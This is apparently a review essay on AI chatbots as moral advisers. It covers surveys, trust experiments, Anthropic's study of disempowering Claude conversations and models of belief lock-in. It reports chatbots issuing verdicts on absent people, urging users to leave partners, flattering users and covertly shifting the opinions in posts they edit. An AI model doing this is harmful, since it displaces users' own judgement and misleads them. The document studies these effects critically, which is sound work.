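*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered surveys that asked 695 Americans how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The researchers wanted to know whether religious people ask more or less often than others. There were reasons to expect religious people to ask less often. Pope Leo XIV has warned against treating AI as an oracle, and an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash.

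People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the largest share of the link to a general habit of asking for moral advice. Religious participants also consulted 13 other nonreligious sources more often. In the researchers' models, this habit accounts for about 70% of the link in one survey and 45% in the other. A stronger belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities accounts for 20% to 25% in both. Belief in objective moral truth didn't help to explain who asks chatbots, although the team had suspected that people who believe in such truth would care less about who conveys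 it.

The explanation by habit is weakened because the researchers measured the habit and chatbot use with the same question and scale, so anyone who tends to give high answers would appear to have both. The explanation by authority is weaker still. In the second survey, religious people's higher opinion of chatbots as moral authorities was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, politics and the other variables. People in both surveys also answered only once, so the results can't show whether religious practice leads anyone to use a chatbot.

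Among religious participants in the second survey, those with better access to other advisers asked chatbots more often. Zheng and colleagues conclude that chatbots add to people's existing advisers instead of replacing them. The evidence is only suggestive, because the pattern disappeared when they measured religiousness by participants' own descriptions. If the conclusion is right, many of the people who ask chatbots most also have a friend or relative who might tell them something different.

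### Preferring a human, choosing the machine's answer

People say they don't want moral advice from a machine, but many of them like it when they read it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), a Wharton School study, examined this with 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style example and had it answer the same letters.

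In a pilot study, people compared answers from GPT-4 and Appiah without knowing who wrote which, and found GPT-4's more useful 57% of the time. A panel of academics and clergy also chose GPT-4's answers slightly more often, though the panel was too small to rule out an even split.

The main experiment randomly divided 642 people into three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and said they would prefer advice from an AI such as ChatGPT over a human expert in 27.4% of cases. The second group read both the expert's and the AI's answers, labelled by source, and chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases. The third group read both answers without labels and chose the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

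The rise from 27% to 47% doesn't necessarily show that people drop their objections once they see how good the advice is, because the researchers asked the groups different questions. People who saw no advice said whom they would rather hear from, while the others said which answer was more useful. A reader could find GPT-4's answer more useful and still wish to have asked Appiah. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the comparison between labelled and unlabelled answers, which doesn't have this problem, the label reduced GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points.

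In Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Terwiesch said that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training. If Appiah is right, readers may like GPT-4's answers partly because the answers resemble what they already think, and the answers' popularity would be poor evidence that the advice is good. Such advice might also pull unusual moral views towards common ones, but the experiment didn't measure this.

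### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine succeeds if a judge can't tell it from a person. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this test to moral reasoning. In the study, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether GPT-4 or a human had written them, then guessed which were which. They rated GPT-4's evaluations more highly but could still tell them from the human ones.

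Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied how people's guesses about who wrote an answer relate to whether they agree with it. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two early OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral content, some were impersonal dilemmas such as diverting a runaway trolley, and some were personal ones such as pushing a stranger off a bridge. Another 230 people then read the answers, guessed who had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the reasons. These readers earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

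They guessed correctly 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% with davinci-003, compared with 50% by chance. Long answers without typing errors made the models easier to identify. When the researchers had another model shorten davinci-002's answers and add mistakes, accuracy fell below 60%.

Overall, participants agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had actually written them. Yet in the personal dilemmas they agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones, clearly so for davinci-003. They often attributed AI answers they liked to a human.

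Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias driven by belief. However, they didn't assign the beliefs, so disagreeing with an answer could instead have led participants to believe a machine wrote it. For example, a participant might read that pushing the stranger is right because five lives outweigh one, find this repellent, and conclude that only a machine could have written it. The data offer some support for this explanation, since words such as "lives" and "save" predicted disagreement, and in the disguised answers participants also took words of this kind as signs of a machine.

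Experiments that assign the label at random are better evidence of bias. *Me vs. the machine?* showed people the same ChatGPT advice under two labels. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it less effective, less authentic and lower in quality than did those who thought another online worker had written it. This result and the seven-point difference in the Wharton study make it fairly certain that people rate moral advice lower when they know a machine wrote it.

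### Why distrust doesn't prevent influence

People can trust an AI's moral advice less than a human's and still be influenced by it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones. They still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules. AI labels had a similar result in Cheng's experiments on flattery.

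One reason may be that people judge an answer by whether it seems good enough. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, while bad reasons could put them off. People seemed to judge each answer separately, without much regard to how the model had done before. If so, a general distrust of AI would have little effect on someone reading a sensible-looking reply about her own family.

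Survey respondents also choose between a human expert and a chatbot, a choice people rarely have in practice. Few people can call a philosophy professor about a dilemma late at night, so the alternative to ChatGPT is often to wait or decide alone. Someone who sincerely prefers a human adviser may therefore still use a chatbot every week.

Distrust probably matters more for who asks a chatbot for moral advice. Experiments that assign chatbots at random include people who would never have consulted one about right and wrong, so the average effect may overstate or understate the effect on people who do. Those people may be easier to influence because they want advice, or harder because they also ask several other people.

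### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Sharma and colleagues instead analysed about 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. No researcher read the raw chats. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest, and software then grouped similar cases and wrote summaries that left out identifying details.

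The ratings cover the three kinds of distortion in the earlier forest example, which affect beliefs about reality, value judgements and actions. Value judgement distortion potential means the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, so its values could displace the user's own. Action distortion potential means the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their values, such as the wording of an apology.

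Opus rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, occasionally asking the chatbot's opinion counts as mild, regularly treating it as the arbiter of right and wrong counts as moderate, and saying something like "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severe. The table shows the approximate rates Anthropic published with the study.

| Distortion potential | Typical severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
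|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions to the chatbot | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each severe rate is below one in a thousand conversations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 50,000 with severe potential for value judgement distortion if its users and model resembled Claude's. They may not, because different products attract different people and answer them differently.

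The rates also varied widely by topic, so an average across all conversations with Claude is a poor guide to the risk for someone asking about her marriage. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of all conversations.

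### What the ratings can miss

Sharma and colleagues checked Opus against human raters and found that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. Errors of one level could still distort the count of rare cases. For value judgements, Opus rated about ten times as many conversations moderate as severe, so if it mistakenly rated about one moderate conversation in ten as severe, those mistakes alone could account for all the severe ratings. The initial filter also missed roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have counted. The researchers say that the method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

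A more basic problem is that the scale for value judgements mostly measures how much the user defers. Anthropic's example of this kind of distortion is someone who is thinking of leaving a job and begins to weigh titles or pay above the creative fulfilment they care about. That could easily happen without any deference. In the thinking-partner experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the chatbots set out several considerations and recommended nothing, which is close to the scale's description of a conversation with no distortion potential. Yet their users' priorities shifted, at least briefly. Chatbots could therefore have a good deal of influence on what people notice even if users rarely defer to them.

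The rater also comes from the same company as the chatbot. If Claude models share a standard for what a healthy relationship looks like, Opus may rate an answer that follows it as balanced, while a rater with different values might call the same answer slanted. Comparing Opus's ratings with those of humans can reveal the slant only if the humans don't share it. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions and rating scales, so other researchers could repeat the rating with another company's model or with people from several cultures.

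### Verdicts, scripts and regret

According to the summaries, users in one group of the more serious conversations asked about a partner over anything from 15 to more than 200 exchanges, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "is this manipulation". Claude called the partner toxic or narcissistic, told users that they deserved better, and sometimes told them to leave. In another group, Claude divided the blame for a conflict into percentages.

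In the nearly 8,000 conversations with moderate or severe value judgement distortion potential, the most common mechanism was judging someone's character, usually that of a person in the user's life who wasn't there to respond. Nearly all the users had asked for a verdict, and few disputed it. This fits poorly with Longo and Kudina's description of users as active and sceptical, which they based on blog posts and online discussions. But Sharma and colleagues selected these conversations because the user was deferring, so we can't tell from them how often users in general push back.

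The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found them for actions in about one conversation in 5,600. Typically, a user had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then came back upset. According to the summaries, these users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Some of the messages had led to a rejection or a worse quarrel, so a few users may have regretted the outcome more than the loss of their own voice.

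The rate for beliefs was about one in 2,100. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or confronting people. Most of them expressed no regret and went on believing.

Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement among the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn against taking this as good news. Their method detects a distorted value mainly when the user complains about it in the same chat. A woman who gradually comes to rank independence above loyalty after many conversations about her family may have no complaint, because she now judges the change by her new priorities. A transcript can't show whether she was persuaded by good reasons or worn down, and it doesn't record what she valued a year earlier. Whether her new priorities are authentically hers is both a philosophical and an empirical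 question.

### A rise with several possible causes

Anthropic keeps most conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied longer-term changes using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10% throughout.

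The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, whereas a new model alone should cause a sudden jump. Personal topics became more common in the sample, but this explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

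Better models alone could produce an apparent rise in disempowerment potential. Suppose that out of 100 rated conversations, 50 are complaints about failures such as broken code and 3 have disempowerment potential. If an improved model cuts the complaints to 20 and nothing else changes, the rate goes from 3 in 100 (3%) to 3 in 70 (4.3%), although the number of users at risk hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations, and there is no reason in the data to favour one.

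### Approval before and after acting

In the same rated conversations, users liked those with disempowerment potential more than average, as mentioned in the discussion of alignment targets. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but users who had adopted false beliefs continued to approve. The rated sample evidently contained some apparent cases of distorted value judgement, though the main sample had none.

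Ratings collected later would therefore identify the user who regrets sending the message, but not the one who still believes the conspiracy theory.

User ratings are only one part of training, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model scored them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how often the chatbot took over the user's judgement.

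This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which users like verdicts and training therefore produces a chatbot that gives them. The preference model favored verdicts only slightly, if at all. It didn't penalize them either, so a chatbot that already tended to give verdicts would have continued to do so. The prompts were artificial and the model that classified the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

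### Which values chatbots express

The ratings of deference don't show what Claude's values were when it gave a verdict. An earlier study by another group at Anthropic, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), examined this by analysing a week of Claude conversations from February 2025. It catalogued more than 3,000 different values in the replies. The most common were practical ones such as helpfulness, professionalism and clarity. Others depended on the subject. For example, Claude was especially likely to bring up healthy boundaries and mutual respect when people asked about romantic relationships.

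That is close to the reply Leila received about her friend Tom in the earlier example. A great many people are hearing about their quarrels in similar terms. This doesn't show that Claude overuses the idea, since people who ask about relationships may often have a problem with boundaries.

The researchers also compared Claude's replies with the values users expressed. Claude strongly supported the user's values in about 28% of the conversations they analysed. It reframed those values in about 7%, acknowledging them and adding another perspective. It strongly resisted them in 3%, mostly when users wanted something unethical or harmful.

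Support was therefore about nine times as common as strong resistance, but this ratio doesn't measure flattery, because most people ask for help with decent aims that a good adviser would also support. To distinguish agreement from mirroring, researchers would need to compare the same model's responses to two people on opposite sides of one quarrel, and records of ordinary use seldom contain such pairs. The figures also come from models that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

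A catalogue of what chatbots express does not easily show what they leave out. The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of researchers, has tested how chatbots handle religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes the work as one of the first systematic studies across faiths. The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026) reports that the chatbots often left religious views out of their answers to ethical questions, although many users expected to find them. The researchers did not test whether including those views would improve the advice.

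Taken with the surveys by Zheng and colleagues, this suggests that religious people ask chatbots for moral advice more often than others do, but that the answers often leave out considerations they might have heard from a priest or rabbi. Unless they also ask one, they may gradually think of fewer religious considerations, though no study has tested this on believers.

### Following the same people for months

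None of these studies measured people's moral views before they began using chatbots and again after months of ordinary use. Public collections of chat logs such as WildChat can show whether users' messages have become less varied, but not what the users believed. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation. They recommend interviews, randomized trials and records of many sessions with the same person.

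A study that filled the gap would recruit several thousand people and measure their moral outlook about once a month for at least six months. Each time, participants would judge new cases, complete a questionnaire on their value priorities, and watch a short filmed scene and report what stood out. The researchers would also collect, with participants' permission, their conversations with whatever chatbot they normally use. Friends or relatives could report on participants' behaviour, such as whether they had made up after a quarrel.

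The researchers could offer a randomly chosen half of the participants a free subscription and encourage them to use it for personal questions. Any difference that then developed between the halves would be due to the offer. Comparing heavy users with light ones wouldn't be enough, because the surveys on religion suggest that people who often ask chatbots for moral advice often ask other people too, and their views might change more in any case.

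Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, each half needs about 16/d² people. For an effect of 0.1, half of what counts as small, each half would need 1,600 people if the offer changed the habits of everyone who received it. If it changed the habits of only 40% of them, the average effect would shrink to 0.04 and each half would need 10,000. Measuring everyone's views beforehand would reduce that number, because the researchers could then adjust for where each person started. If early and late scores correlated at 0.66, as the trolley judgements did over a week, about 5,600 people in each half would be enough.

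It would also have to start soon, or recruit people who have so far avoided chatbots. Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of American adults already use one every day. Their first measurement would already reflect any influence chatbots have had on them.

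## Models of the loop between users and the systems trained on them

Researchers have mostly used equations and simulations to study what happens when chatbots change people's views and developers then train the next chatbot on those views. In these models, a whole population and its chatbot can influence each other for hundreds of rounds. Following people for months would show how chatbots change individuals, but not the effects of this retraining.

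### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that the loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence will hardly change. They use "lock-in" for any state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and persists while alternatives dwindle.

Suppose Leila and 99 other people want to know how often a friendship survives a serious quarrel. Leila has seen a few such quarrels and thinks the answer is about one time in three. She and the others each tell a chatbot their estimates. The developer trains the next version on these conversations, so its answer combines what the users believed. When Leila asks, it answers "about a third", and she takes this as independent confirmation, even though her own estimate went into it. She now states her view more firmly, and the version after that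 learns a firmer view, although nobody has observed another quarrel.

The first time Leila asks, she is right to learn from the chatbot's pooled estimate, because nearly all of it comes from the other 99 people. The error begins in the next round, when the chatbot counts beliefs that already contain its own last answer as new evidence. Qiu and colleagues think this happens because developers treat people's feedback as independent of the chatbot, while users treat the chatbot as a neutral third party.

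### A threshold for lock-in

In the mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate the same fixed number. At each step, each person makes a new observation with some random error and hears other beliefs. A belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which is how sure the speaker is of the estimate. The listener averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Before averaging, the listener multiplies each speaker's precision by their trust in that speaker, so a trust of 1 leaves the precision unchanged and a trust of 0.1 reduces it to a tenth.

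The trust matrix lists how much each party trusts every other. For one chatbot and N − 1 users, it looks like this:

| Listener | Trust in the chatbot | Trust in user 1 | Trust in user 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | … |
| User 1 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | … |
| User 2 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | … |
| … | λ2 | 0 | 0 | … |

Here λ1 is the chatbot's trust in each user, which represents how strongly its training follows what users think, and λ2 is each user's trust in the chatbot. The zeros among the users mean that they never talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone locks in to a wrong value if

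(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

and converges on the truth otherwise. For 100 users, small differences in trust decide the outcome:

| Trust each way | (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 | Convergence on the truth |
| 0.10 | 100 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 | Convergence on the truth, with overconfidence along the way |
| 0.11 | 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21 | Lock-in |

The threshold is 1 because above it, old evidence gains weight on every trip round the loop. Suppose each of 100 users starts with one unit of evidence. With a trust of 0.11, the chatbot counts each unit at 0.11 and ends up with 11 units. Each user then counts those 11 units at 0.11 and gets back 1.21. Old evidence therefore grows by 21% per trip, reaching about 45 times its original weight after 20 trips. New observations arrive at a steady rate, so they soon make almost no difference. With a trust of 0.09,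 the original unit shrinks to 0.81 after one trip and 0.66 after two, and new observations eventually outweigh it.

As printed, the theorem is about each person's average of her own observations, which would reach the truth in any case. The proof is about the belief that combines those observations with what she has heard, and the result makes sense only for that belief.

The theorem shows that the final belief will not be exactly right, but this "false belief" need not be far off. If 100 people make independent errors, the early average that they lock in could be very close to the truth. A large error would require many people to start with the same mistake, which the model rules out by assuming independent errors. Real populations often share mistakes, so lock-in could be worse for them than in the model.

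A developer could reduce double counting by tracking where each report came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this in a small, very artificial simulation. In each of three rounds, a language model receives a report derived from an AI, followed by repetitions of it from one to three simulated people. The more the simulated people trust the report, the more of them repeat it. The proposed method modestly lowered the average number of repetitions, from 5.4 to 4.5 with one model and from 5.0 to 4.3 with another, where the minimum was three.

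### From estimates to moral views

Qiu and colleagues apply their hypothesis to values as well as facts, and mention slavery and racism as harmful beliefs on which a population might converge. The theorem concerns a number that has a true value and that people can keep measuring, so it doesn't cover moral beliefs. Nobody can measure, for example, what a friend who cancels on your birthday owes you. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers, and if no such answers exist, "locking in to a wrong value" has no clear meaning.

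Double counting can still happen. If Leila tells a chatbot that a good friend never cancels, and a later version agrees with her, she may treat the agreement as a second opinion and become more certain without hearing a new reason.

The threshold also depends on how trust changes as the group grows. If trust stayed constant, lock-in would be almost unavoidable for a popular chatbot, since with a million users a trust of just over 0.001 each way would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each person's view less weight in a larger group. If the chatbot averages its users' views, so that λ1 is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out and lock-in requires λ2 to be greater than 1, which means people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Surveys suggest that most people don't trust AI that much on moral questions, although its advice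 still influences them.

Real users also talk to each other, which makes lock-in easier in this model. The general version of the theorem uses the trust matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which beliefs grow in the long run each time people pass them on. Lock-in again begins when this factor exceeds 1. For 100 users with a trust of 0.09, the factor is 0.9. If each user also places a trust of 0.1 in each of three friends, it rises to about 1.06. The friends add to lock-in when they repeat what they heard from the same chatbot, because this recirculates old evidence. They help when they share their own observations, or when people listen to them instead of the chatbot.

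In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study users who listen to one another from the start. Each person makes one observation, and her belief at every later step is a weighted average of other people's beliefs and the AI's latest answer. The weights add up to one, so old evidence can't grow as it does in Qiu's model. Everyone eventually agrees, even without AI, but the AI changes how far the consensus lies from the plain average of the original observations, which is the best estimate available.

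In a hypothetical town where a large group and a small one each talk mostly among themselves, the large group's early opinions already count for too much. An AI retrained quickly on current opinions learns this imbalance and passes it back to everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when retraining is fast enough, no range of training weights (how much each group's opinions count in training) reliably improves on having no AI across the plausible networks. When retraining is slow enough, some weights do. Giving the small group extra weight can help if the groups mix moderately, but it can backfire if they hardly mix. Local systems, each trained on people who know about one topic, improve learning in all the environments the researchers consider. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

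This result applies to moral opinion a little better than the lock-in theorem does. The final consensus is a weighted average of people's initial opinions, so the weights measure how much each person influenced it, whether or not anyone was right. The result is still a poor guide to how much moral disagreement will remain, because the model always ends in complete agreement.

### One hundred simulated people

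Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with beliefs expressed in words. They had GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, play 100 people who each held an opinion on a question from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to dispute their opinions. The same model also played an authority that drew its views from these simulated people, though they believed it was an expert. In each round, they consulted the authority and updated their opinions.

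The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds almost everyone was close to 0.9. All four topics ended near 0.9 or 0.1, and the researchers report the same pattern across eight runs.

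The instructions explain some of this. The authority was told to choose one of the group's existing beliefs, so the others could easily disappear. The simulated people were told to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the question complex, so it isn't surprising that opinions ended at the extremes. Nobody received any new evidence during the 200 rounds, whereas the people in the theorem make a new observation at every step.

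Language models also don't reliably simulate how people change their minds. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics before and after they read comments from the same Reddit forum. They then had six language models simulate each participant. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, though by smaller amounts, and most gave too many neutral answers. They came close to participants' final opinions only when the researchers gave them the participants' real initial opinions.

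Qiu and colleagues started from real opinions, but after the first round each simulated person started from an opinion that a model had produced. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate this way over many rounds. People who keep their opinions more often than the simulated people did would probably converge more slowly, if at all. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen in conversation, but not how likely it is.

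### A year of ChatGPT messages

Qiu and colleagues used WildChat for evidence from real users. This public collection contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, through a separate website. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. A language model then extracted the concepts in the rest, such as "climate change" or "meditation", and software arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

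The paper's main measure of diversity is how far apart pairs of concepts drawn from users' messages are on the tree. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are all identical.

Over the year, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both groups. It also tended to fall with use among the heaviest users but rise among light users, perhaps because newcomers keep discovering new things to ask. Dissatisfied users may also have stopped early and dropped out of the comparison.

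The researchers then examined three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend changes slope at a given point. If other influences on users change gradually, a sudden change in slope suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the slope decreased at all three dates. The results for the last GPT-3.5 switch were less clear on other measures, one of which showed a rise that was not quite statistically significant.

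A further check on the most active 1% of users adjusted for who each user was, the passage of time and several other differences. The estimated effect of switches on diversity was negative for all six measures but statistically significant for only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

The switch dates weren't randomized, and a new version may be better at some tasks, refuse more requests or attract different users. Any of these could make messages less varied. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why the drops in variety occurred, and they assume that each new version was trained on more recent human data. Even if a new version did cause a drop, that wouldn't show that it was repeating users' own beliefs back to them.

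The measure also captures what people write about, not which side they take. A user who argues for abortion and one who argues against it count as similar because both mention abortion. The WildChat data therefore provide little evidence about moral judgement. They are somewhat more relevant to moral perception, since a narrower range of concepts could mean that people raise fewer considerations, at least when they talk to a chatbot.

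### Assistants that hold people to earlier values

Lock-in can also happen without people becoming more alike, if each person's assistant keeps pulling her back towards her past values. Tomašev and colleagues extended their single-user model to 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. Each user's values have 60 dimensions, 40 that apply to everyone and 20 that matter only within a local group. As before, each assistant draws its user back towards its record of her values, but users' values now also move towards the average of their neighbours' values.

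They then changed the circumstances suddenly and measured how long people's values took to fit them again. The stronger the pull, the longer recovery took. After an extreme change, a population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 was still badly adapted when the simulation ended. Its members kept using their assistants heavily, caught in the trust trap described earlier.

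In another version, circumstances themselves respond to what people value, as laws and institutions do. If outside pressures alone would change norms at speed v, the actual speed is

v / (1 + (κ / w) × (1 + α / λ))

where κ is how quickly institutions follow people's values, and w, α and λ are again people's speed of learning, the assistants' pull and their speed of updating. If κ equals w, norms change at half of v without the pull. With a pull equal to λ, they change at a third of v. Slow assistants then hold back institutions, which give people less reason to change.

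Updating an assistant quickly works better in Tomašev's model, because users keep learning from a changing world and an outdated record holds them back. Slow retraining works better in Acemoglu's, where people observe the world only once, so rapid retraining mainly recycles opinions that the AI has already influenced. A developer would need to know which situation is closer to real moral life. The answer may differ between questions, since views on new technology have to keep up with events but views on promises may not.

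Tomašev and colleagues also treat every move towards new circumstances as an improvement, so their model doesn't distinguish moral progress from the erosion of human rights. They admit that if society were eroding human rights, assistants that held people to their earlier values might protect those rights.

The paper's extension for shared principles is more relevant to today's chatbots, whose developers train them partly on a written constitution. Suppose two groups have no contact with each other and live in different circumstances, which suit values of +1 and −1. If assistants follow only their own users and circumstances stay the same, the groups end up at +1 and −1. If each assistant also follows a constitution that sits at 0, as strongly as it follows its users, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the paper's default settings for learning and pull, which is half as far apart.

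### One shared drift or many separate confirmations

A population can change in several ways that look the same on a single measure. Suppose five people rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, how wrong it is to break a promise to a friend for the sake of work.

| What chatbots do | The five ratings | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Move everyone the same way | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 2 |
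| Draw everyone to the middle | 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Confirm what each person thinks | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.8 |

The second row matches what Rahman and colleagues found with their thinking partners, a brief shift towards personal focus without detectable convergence. Teng and colleagues got a result similar to the third row, but they had instructed their chatbot to push ratings towards the middle. The flattering chatbots in Cheng's experiments could lead to the outcome in the last row if people on both sides of a quarrel used them.

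A shared drift is probably harder for users to notice. If Leila's chatbot makes her less forgiving, a friend may tell her so, but not if the friend's chatbot has had the same effect. Someone whose chatbot merely confirms her views will still meet people who disagree, though she may be less willing to listen to them.

The best recent evidence that different models shift opinions in similar directions comes from a study of AI-assisted writing. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion and the death penalty. They told the models to preserve the original meaning, but the edits still shifted the opinions expressed. The shifts were mostly similar across models from different companies, for example towards gun control and against atheism.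 The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, so testing a model's stated opinions could fail to show how it changes the opinions in other people's writing.

They also modelled what happens when such edits spread through a social network. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1, so a post at 0.5 reads as 0.55. If people weight their original opinion at 0.2 and the posts they read at 0.8, opinion settles at about 0.64. The initial edit of 0.05 grows into a shift of 0.14 because people respond to edited posts and the AI then edits their responses. This example assumes every post passes through the same AI, which is far from true today. LinkedIn has since dropped the editing feature that helped inspire the study.

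Evidence from conversations is less consistent. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* analysis from March 2026, found that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from extreme positions. According to the news site Hvylya, Grok drew users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left. Users' views would then converge, but only partly in the same direction. *AI Pandering* (2026) found instead that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations about immigration, elections and vaccines, most strongly when that view was extreme.

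Both findings could be true, since a chatbot may move towards a user while the user moves towards the centre. But both studies used language models to simulate the users. This is a particular problem for Burn-Murdoch's result, because Pohl found that simulated people give too many neutral answers, which could account for some of the moderation.

Most evidence about moral views still concerns what models write. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compares a model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with large surveys of people's values. The model's answers varied with the language, but not in a way that preserved the moral differences between countries. Those differences might shrink if people everywhere came to rely on such a model, but the study did not measure whether users' views change. Grimmett, writing for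 the University of Southern California, describes an opinion paper in which Zhivar Sourati, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues argue that chatbots are standardizing how people write and think. That paper doesn't measure moral views either.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalized chatbots replace one large echo chamber, in which users drift together, with many small ones. Their formula suggests that these small echo chambers require unusual trust. With one user and one chatbot, N − 1 is 1, so λ1 × λ2 must exceed 1, and at least one of the two must give the other more weight than itself. A flattering chatbot could meet that condition. If it gives the user's opinion twice the weight of its own evidence, she needs to trust it only a little more than half as much as she trusts herself.

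## When is it acceptable for an AI to change someone's values?

Simulations can show how quickly a population's views might converge. But to decide whether anyone should try to stop this, developers and users also need a standard for which changes in a person's values are acceptable.

Suppose Graham thinks depression is mostly a lack of willpower. His younger brother has hardly left his bed for a week, and Graham asks a chatbot to help him prepare a stern talk. If the chatbot writes the talk, it strengthens his view. If it suggests that he first ask his brother what the mornings are like, he may come to see his brother as ill rather than lazy. If it declines to discuss families, he will probably go ahead with the talk. Every option affects him, and a year of such conversations might also change which values he prioritizes.

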